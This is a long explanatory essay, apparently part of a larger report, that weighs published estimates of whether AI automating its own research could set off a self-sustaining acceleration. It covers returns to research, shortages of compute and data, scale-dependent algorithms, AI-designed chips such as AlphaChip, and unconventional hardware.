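The index measures general ability, but only part of that ability has to feed back into research for the loop to continue. Cunningham and colleagues call this part *narrow* ability, which helps improve algorithms, and distinguish it from *broad* ability, which is useful across the economy. An AI might become superhuman at making training code efficient, and keep getting better at it, while improving only slowly at running a business or treating patients.

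They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to other work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, so the AI's owner could still gain a large advantage. The acceleration might also become general, because an AI working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn new skills from very little data, which would help with almost everything.

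The difference matters for wide distribution because a developer with a runaway lead in narrow ability could quickly outdo its rivals in AI research without necessarily dominating them in anything else.

### When AI can do only part of the work

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

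Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. *Ability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. Progress in one can't make up for a lack of progress in the other.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research output. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, even an unlimited supply of AI workers raises output only about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them.

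If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the fixed supply of chips limits research output. Say a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 2,000. Its output can never exceed that of 3,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do almost every task, because the same chips have to do more of the work.

An explosion therefore requires returns above one on both sides. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the rate at which efficiency has doubled (about 1.33 times a year) by the rate at which the number of staff at frontier developers has doubled (about 1.24 times a year).

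Ability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of this growth came from better software, and the rest from more compute. Tadepalli estimates from how long people took on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. This gives ability returns of 3.45.

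That number depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. If Tadepalli includes every task over one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates much less of the remaining work, and the returns fall to about 1.4. If he instead assumes that people's work and AI's work can't substitute for each other at all, the returns fall to about 1.3. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5.

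To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ability and efficiency improve fast enough (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only ability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out some possible bottlenecks, especially compute for experiments. It also leaves out some ways an explosion could be easier. In the model, AI never fully automates research, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would be treated only as more efficient at that task. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower returns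 of the two in 80% of simulations.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency combines four estimates that measure quite different things. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on hard science questions, without gains from hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
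| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it is about running models, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, while the others are mostly about training. But the first estimate covers only a few open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, and it ranges from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which would give returns of 0.5 to 2.2.

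The fourth estimate is far below the rest. It comes from researchers who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They estimate that efficiency rose about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depended on the size of the training run. The remaining gain was only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. This makes an explosion on fixed hardware less likely, because training runs there can't keep growing.

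Fixed hardware may limit progress less than it seems to. Developers have had more compute every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed stock of chips might look instead for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

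The same uncertainty affects their own result. The highest estimate they list for the whole process of making a model is a tenfold gain a year. If that were right and research inputs had still only tripled, returns would be about 2.1. Each point on Epoch AI's index would then need to add only about 7% more research, so the 9% they calculate would be enough. At the lowest estimate they list, a 1.5-fold gain a year, each point would need to add more than 40%.

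The result depends almost as much on how researchers count the inputs. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Counting compute for experiments as well raises the growth of research inputs to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. Returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, so this change alone would be enough to make progress slow down instead.

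### Why the results differ, and what would settle it

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions. Eth, Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's improvements in AI are already enough to sustain further improvement. The feedback loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later, when people no longer have to do part of the work.

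The models also differ in which benefits of efficiency they include. In Ord's equation, greater efficiency means more AI researchers on the same chips. In the main calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, it means a more capable model, but not more copies. They show in an appendix that including the extra copies could make the process accelerate even if the gains in ability alone were too small to do so. They suspect this effect is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

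The most useful thing to measure would be how quickly efficiency is improving at frontier developers. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency improvements led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

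A developer could measure the returns to research directly. It could compare how much compute its best methods from a year ago and its best methods today need to train and run a model that reaches the same scores. Repeating the comparison with training runs of several sizes would also show how far the gains depend on scale. The developer could then estimate the returns by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research inputs. Outsiders can't do this well, because they don't know how much compute most models released since 2024 required.

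Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much extra model ability helps researchers. For example, a developer could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. The results would replace the survey answers behind the 9% figure and show whether the value of each point is rising.

Even good measurements might not settle the question if the returns are very close to one, as the two worked cases suggest. For now, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware seems about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all the research. A large speed-up that eventually fades is more likely, and might be all that a leading developer needs.

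## Whether AI research would run short of computing power or data

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, which takes chips. If a developer added a million AI researchers but no chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Jones's equation doesn't include this limit on computing power.

The researchers could use less computing power in each experiment and choose experiments more carefully, but sceptics think this would help only until the experiments were as efficient as possible. After that, the researchers' chips would limit how many experiments they could run each month, and progress would slow because ideas keep getting harder to find.

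### Doubling the researchers or the chips

Economists call two inputs perfect complements when they must be used in fixed proportions, so that adding more of only one doesn't increase output. For example, a laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 chips might run 100 experiments a month, each needing exactly one researcher and one chip. Hiring another 100 researchers would not let it run more experiments, because they would have no chips to use. Buying another 100 chips without hiring anyone would not help either.

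But the extra researchers might plan the experiments better and learn more from each one. The extra chips might let the other laboratory try ideas that it would otherwise have had to think through. Both laboratories would then make faster progress, because researchers and chips can partly replace each other.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily companies can substitute between chips and researchers. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is two. Below the critical value of one, research with a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are.

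The table shows how many times as fast research would go with more researchers and the same chips, if both inputs mattered equally at the start.

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A thousand times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

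Doubling the number of researchers has almost the same effect in every row except the first. A company that has only ever doubled its staff therefore has little evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do.

### What companies' past choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could see how far companies shifted towards more compute per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers strong substitutes.

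A developer whose largest model has grown tenfold may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about it. They therefore tried an alternative model that replaces a company's total research compute with the number of experiments it can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this model, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers would add almost nothing.

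Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below one, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of humans could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right, and they warn that the data are poor. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu, by contrast, estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took under a tenth of its research budget that year. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in the data, although the alternative model is supposed to measure the effect of such changes.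 Whitfill and Wu admit that that model's estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value, when they calculated compute prices differently.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. On this assumption, if compute grew half as fast, METR's time horizon would also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they predict that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. They call the assumption contestable. Because it rules out a software intelligence explosion, their forecast isn't evidence against one.

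More evidence of this kind probably won't settle the question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that both sides rely on weaker evidence than most people realise. A developer could learn more by giving some research teams extra chips and others extra staff, then comparing their results.

### Improvements that need large training runs

A developer with enough compute for experiments may still lack the compute to benefit from what it finds, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. It made little difference to the small models researchers tested it on in 2019, but became crucial as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, another change to the network's design, helped models of all sizes.

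Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how much past progress depended on scale. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They also compared the transformer with an older type of network, the LSTM, which needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

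They extended this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012. (The 6,930-fold estimate that Tadepalli used comes from an earlier version of this work.) The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they included accounted for a factor of only about 2.6. For small training runs, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold.

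This suggests that much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from just two, which became more valuable as training runs grew. If developers keep training larger transformers of the same design, the transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the design itself is no more efficient than before. On fixed hardware, efficiency would improve only through new discoveries.

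A rough calculation in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, based on the earlier figures, suggests that algorithmic progress would have been about half as fast without growth in training compute. That would roughly halve estimates of the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the level needed for progress to accelerate.

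For the estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their LSTM experiments to 2023 runs that used about 100,000 times as much compute. They left out the training methods behind reasoning models, which have produced much of the recent progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well.

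But Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect of scale. They treat mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network at a time, as twice as efficient at every size. Two other studies cited by Forethought estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains in larger training runs.

Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely later. If some improvements can be noticed only on larger clusters, there might be many more of them to find in an explosion that starts after years of hardware growth. Past returns would then be a poor guide to future returns, which could be higher or lower.

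### Ways around a shortage of chips

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other, in other industries. If these estimates applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make it at most 2 to 100 times as fast, depending on the estimate. The elasticity for American manufacturing, about 0.7, implies a limit of roughly six times. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible. He expects the elasticity for AI research to be between 0.83 and 1, partly because AI researchers can save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

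Researchers short of computing power could, for instance, run smaller experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of a given ability. Small experiments are useful when their results carry over to large models, as they did for the training algorithm Muon. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that does badly in small tests might never be tested at the large scale where it would have done well.

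Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if a company's typical researchers were all as good as its best, and their median answer was six times. In the hypothetical budget described earlier, a company spends $500 million testing 300 ideas on a small scale and the best 20 on a larger one. If five of them work, a company with perfect judgement would test only those five on the larger scale, for $50 million. It could get ten times as many improvements from the same chips, but it could make this gain only once. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were far from having such judgement.

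Davidson's best argument comes from the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it apparently didn't. This is a serious problem for Whitfill and Wu's alternative model. However, growing training runs also made older discoveries such as the transformer more valuable, which could have hidden a slowdown in new discoveries.

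Extrapolating from small experiments has also failed in at least one important case. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The rule was wrong for large models, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correct rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scales.

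Davidson argues that an intelligence explosion needs only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by compute. Even if testing new architectures takes enormous amounts of compute, AI might still improve the software around a model or its training data. This makes an explosion hard to rule out, but such improvements would still have to add up to enough progress to cause one.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. At the normal rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain a year, that rise would take over ten years. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of a similar rise at about 15%, so the two disagree less than their arguments suggest.

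A leading developer could gain a great advantage from much less. Even at the lower end of Davidson's range, a thousand times as many researchers would make research about ten times as fast. The elasticity probably isn't close to zero, since METR thinks AI assistance has already sped up Anthropic's research considerably. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to end an acceleration early than to prevent a large speed-up.

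### Whether AI would run out of things to learn from

Ho's best guess is that better software makes training about ten times as efficient each year. That would be about a millionfold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, but the two models' designs don't differ enough to explain it. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Developers used to train mainly on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written to teach particular skills.

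*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared how much newer data and newer model designs improved training efficiency. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. The main benefit of newer designs may also be that they make very large training runs possible.

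If data matters this much, fixed hardware may be less of an obstacle. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. But most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve the data only up to a limit.

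Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds two difficulties. Developers currently get their best data from human experts and human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for longer. It will also lack material about its own inventions. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of articles and programs, but no such material will exist for a method that an AI has just invented.

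Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they affect each step about equally. If one step would have taken four months and the next would have taken one, a 50% delay makes them take six months and six weeks. This argument is reasonable as long as the delay doesn't grow. But if AI has to think much longer at each step to produce better data, it will use more inference compute, and the shortage of data will lead to a shortage of chips.

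#### Learning from the outside world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly make it good at everything else. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise. It can practise programming because code is the work itself, but for most jobs the available text only describes the work. A model that has read plenty of advice about a board game can write convincing advice and still play badly.

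He thinks learning more from each example can't help when there are no examples. Simulations have a similar problem, because some information doesn't exist until people act. A company can't find out what customers will choose by simulating customers whose preferences it doesn't know. AI would therefore have to learn through slow and expensive use across the economy, and a system that improved only on its developer's tests might merely appear superintelligent.

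Forethought answers this kind of objection by distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, then found that it also worked for images and sound. AI researchers could look for an algorithm that learns as quickly as a person, and check that it works on unfamiliar games and accounting software. Collecting enough real-world data might then be easy. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

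These examples are encouraging, but they include only successes, and nobody has found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. Companies might also refuse to share their data, though Forethought expects many to sell it or have AI trained on it for their exclusive use.

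Reed's objection applies mainly to broad ability. An AI that does AI research can practise on real problems inside the company, and its developer can see whether the resulting models are better. A runaway lead in narrow ability could therefore begin without wide deployment. It might still begin late, because there are few detailed records of good research judgement for an AI to learn from. Forethought agrees that this could delay the automation of AI research.

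### Who could start the process

If small experiments are enough, a small team could start a local explosion. An H100 chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could run one of Patel and Han's largest experiments (10^19 operations) in about seven hours. A start-up with 1,000 such chips could run over a million of these experiments a year. Hanson's twenty people with rented computers would then have enough hardware, though they might still lack the ideas.

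Small companies would be excluded if the research required experiments near the scale of the frontier. If the largest training runs use 10^26 operations, an experiment at 1% of that scale would take one chip about 80 years. The start-up could run only about a dozen such experiments a year, while OpenAI could run more than 10,000 with half of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents it used at the end of 2025. Only companies with very large clusters could then start an intelligence explosion. It could still be local, but in a weaker sense than Hanson's.

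An intelligence explosion that needed deployment would hardly be local, because the developer would depend on customers and on other companies' data, and rivals would have time to see what it was doing. Reed thinks organisations with valuable data would have much more bargaining power than they realise. Exclusive contracts could keep some of the gains inside one developer, but its progress would still depend on how quickly other people adopted its products.

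Large experiments seem to be what AI research is most likely to need, at least for the methods that matter most. Small experiments can find useful improvements, but the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured grew with scale. A team with few chips would have struggled to recognise or use them.

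## Hardware that could feed the process

A developer whose automated research is limited by a shortage of chips can buy more, but so can its rivals. It would gain more if its own AI made chips better or more plentiful, because those chips could run more AI researchers, which could then improve the next chips. However, other companies design and make most of the hardware, so this kind of growth is harder to keep inside one organisation.

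### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- *Software:* AI finds better algorithms and data, and developers use them to train better AI.
- *Chip technology:* AI does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and machine makers such as ASML. The same number of factories then produce better chips.
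- *Chip production:* Robots build and run chip factories, and mine the raw materials, so the world has more chips.

| Loop | Delay in each cycle | Separate firms needed | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | 1 | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | About 6 | 65% | A millionfold |
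| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | Thousands | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The chances and gains are Forethought's very rough estimates, and they assume that AI has fully automated the work and that nothing like regulation or war gets in the way. The numbers of firms are rough minimums for today's industry. The six firms are an AI developer, a chip designer, and makers of design software, memory, finished chips and the machines that print them. Google is both a developer and a designer, so it would need only about four other firms. For chip production, ASML alone has about 5,000 suppliers.

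Better chips also increase a developer's computing power only gradually, because it has to replace the chips it already has. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and a developer can replace a quarter of its chips in the first year, its total computing power rises by only 25% that year. A software improvement that doubled the useful work done by every chip would take full effect as soon as the developer installed it.

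Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or even one company, and the chip loops to spread it among the firms and countries that make hardware. This seems right about bargaining power, since TSMC could refuse to manufacture a developer's chips or charge more for them. But wide distribution depends on who has the AI, and supplying a developer doesn't give a chipmaker AI of its own. If all the suppliers sold their best products to one developer, the chip loops would widen that developer's lead.

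### Chips designed by AI

Chip design is the part of the hardware loop with the shortest delay, because a factory can often start making a new design without new machines. Still, designing the most advanced chips takes 18 to 36 months and costs $450 million to $650 million, of which 50–70% is human labour, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in a company that promises to fix this, so it has a reason to overstate the problem. The delay matters far more than the cost to a company like Amazon.

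Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of the work. It handles placement, which means deciding where the components go within one block of a chip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the steps:

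1. AlphaChip divides the block into a grid and groups its many tiny logic cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the large components, such as memory arrays, on the grid one at a time.
3. A conventional program positions the clusters around them.
4. AlphaChip scores the layout by the length of the wiring, how tightly the components are packed and how congested the wiring is.
5. It adjusts the network to make high-scoring layouts more likely, then tries again.

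The network can also practise on other blocks first. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that, on one open-source processor, a network that had practised took six hours to produce a result that an unpractised network only came close to after 48 hours.

Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, a chip for AI, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. According to The Decoder, the wires in the v5e layouts were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Goldie and colleagues say the margin grew with each generation. Shorter wires save power and reduce delays, but placement is only one step in chip design, and making the wires in some blocks 3% shorter doesn't make the whole chip 3% faster.

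#### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google researchers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than people's in under six hours. In early 2023, a group including Cheng and Kahng reported that older methods did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had not pre-trained the network, had stopped its training early, had used too little computing power and had tested it on outdated chips. They also described a blind test at Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with several ties. *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024, after a second round of peer review.

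Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests to address most of these objections. They used Google's pre-trained network, trained it for twice the recommended number of rounds and added more modern circuits. The older methods still did better on most of the circuits. For a small processor called Ariane, AlphaChip took 36 hours with eight graphics chips and 576 processor threads. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually accepts fewer that make the layout worse, got a better score in 11 hours with 80 threads and no graphics chips. A commercial tool took about two minutes and produced wires 17% shorter than AlphaChip's, though AlphaChip did better on timing.

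They also found that AlphaChip's score was a poor predictor of the finished layout's quality, a weakness shared by other automated research.

Neither side is neutral, since Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a company based on this research and Kahng helped create one of the rival methods. Outsiders can't test AlphaChip on Google's own chips, because Google hasn't released all the data and code. Google keeps using it, which is decent evidence that it works there. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the trust of the TPU engineers, who had no reason to accept worse layouts. But Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats the best conventional tools, and even by Google's figures, the improvement is modest.

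#### Ricursive and other start-ups

Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, is separate from Recursive, the start-up that wants to automate AI research. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced on 26 January that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, less than two months after its launch. Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia's investment arm took part. The money will pay for researchers and computing power to speed up chip design and "ultimately to use AI to design its own silicon substrate", which is the chip-technology loop.

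*AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, a Swedish report from etn.se, explains that Ricursive wants to speed up only the part of chip design that comes after engineers have settled the specification and architecture and have written and verified the logic. If those earlier steps take half of a 24-month project, the project would still take a year even if Ricursive made the rest instantaneous, and the factory would then need months to make the chips.

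CIOL, an Indian technology site, noted in January that Ricursive had no commercial chip on the market. Ricursive's main public result since then is a language model. In *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, Ricursive Intelligence says that it developed the model from scratch for $32 million and that another version of it runs the company's chip-design platform, but it doesn't say how good the platform's chips are. Ricursive also chose the model's design to run well on Nvidia's existing chips, so it is not yet fitting hardware to AI.

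Ripple shows how a small developer can improve its methods using little compute. By its own measurements, Ricursive reached a given standard on code with up to 16 times less compute than the published method it started from, because it tested changes on small models first. It also found that one promising change stopped helping when the model reached four billion parameters, so it dropped that change.

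Whether faster chip design would spread advances or concentrate them depends on who gets to use it. *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design* (Hawley, 2026) reports that Goldie has said Ricursive may later use its fast design process itself. Two much smaller companies have raised money in the same field. *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan to let any company have its own chips designed and verified by AI. *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design* (Metinko, 2026) covers a start-up whose founder used to work at IBM and Nvidia. If such tools become common, more developers will be able to get good chips without Nvidia or Google.

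Nvidia also uses AI to design chips. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that its chief scientist, Bill Dally, would like to tell an AI to design a new graphics chip and go skiing for a couple of days while it does the job, but that Nvidia is still far from being able to do this.

### Unconventional computing

Other companies want to replace the ordinary digital chip. To relieve a shortage of compute, their machines would have to train or run today's AI models faster or more cheaply within a few years.

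#### Analogue and brain-inspired chips

Ordinary chips use a lot of energy moving a model's parameters between memory and processor. An analogue chip can avoid this by storing each parameter as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily current flows through it). The chip applies a voltage for each input, and the current through each component equals voltage times conductance. If the voltages are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the conductances are 3 and 4 microsiemens, the currents are 0.6 and 0.4 microamps, which add up to 1.0 microamps on a shared wire. The circuit has then done two multiplications and an addition, the main operations in a neural network, without fetching the parameters from memory.

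Analogue values are noisy, and converting them to digital ones takes energy. Training a model on analogue chips is harder than running a finished one, because training changes the parameters many times by very small amounts. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters on five analogue chips. Ripple, which is small for a current language model, has over 1,400 times as many parameters.

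IBM's NorthPole chip is digital but borrows from the brain by putting memory next to the processing units. In 2024, IBM reported that in its own tests, 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with three billion parameters and produced each token, or piece of a word, in under a millisecond. NorthPole can't train models, and a model with a trillion parameters would need more than 5,000 cards at the same ratio of cards to parameters.

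The largest investment in this area is in Unconventional AI, led by Naveen Rao, who previously ran AI at the software company Databricks. It aims to build computers that use the physical behaviour of their circuits to run neural networks, as analogue chips do. CIOL reports that it raised $475 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. It did not yet have a product. The company has enough money to build and test several designs, but a new type of chip also needs software, a factory that can make it in large numbers and customers willing to rewrite their code. The company is therefore unlikely to supply much of a frontier developer's compute within a few years.

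#### Optical computing

Optical processors do some of the same multiplications with light. In 2025, researchers at the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that an optical processor ran several existing neural networks almost as accurately as an ordinary chip. It performed about 65 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. An Nvidia H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion comparable operations a second on 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per watt. The result was an advance for optical computing, but using this processor instead of an H100 wouldn't save a developer electricity.

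Neurophos, which raised $110 million in January 2026, claims that its much smaller optical components will outperform Nvidia's chips many times over, but it doesn't expect to sell them until about 2028. Light is more likely to help sooner by carrying data between ordinary chips, which often sit idle waiting for data from one another. Lightmatter itself now mainly sells this kind of connection. Any developer could buy it, so it would probably raise everyone's computing power and not just the leader's.

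#### Quantum computing

Quantum computers are the least likely to help with AI. They could greatly speed up a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules, but training a language model requires processing trillions of words with billions of parameters. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer estimate that even an optimistic future quantum computer would move data in and out about 10,000 times more slowly than one ordinary graphics chip. Their estimate is fairly persuasive because Troyer's employer, Microsoft, is trying to build such a machine.

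Existing quantum computers are also tiny. In 2024, Google used 101 of the qubits, or quantum bits, on its Willow chip to store a single error-corrected qubit. The result was important because adding qubits made errors rarer, but one error-corrected qubit is very far from enough to hold a neural network. PsiQuantum, one of the best-funded quantum companies, raised $1 billion in September 2025. That investment could eventually lead to advances in chemistry or materials science, and so perhaps to better chips, but not to quantum computers that train current AI models in the next few years.

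MLPerf would be a good test for all of these machines. It is a public set of benchmarks in which companies train or run the same AI models and publish the results for others to check. A result there showing that a new machine beat current Nvidia chips on a large language model would be far better evidence than a company's own forecast.

### How weak loops add up

Ordinary chips that improve a little faster could matter more than any of these machines, because gains in hardware and software multiply. Suppose software returns are 0.86, meaning that software efficiency doubles 0.86 times when research effort doubles. A software explosion on fixed hardware would then slow down. But if the same AI researchers also improve chips, with returns of 0.3, each doubling of research effort also doubles chip performance 0.3 times. Together, these gains let the AI do 2^(0.86 + 0.3), or about 2.2, times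 as much research. Because this is more than double, progress accelerates, even though neither software nor chip gains could have sustained it alone.

In this simple case, the outcome depends on whether the returns add up to more than one. Chip research may well make up the shortfall. Forethought notes that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The returns to AI's thinking alone must be lower, since chip research also needs laboratories and expensive machines.

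*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many fields of research. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This can happen even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as it learns to do them fast enough.

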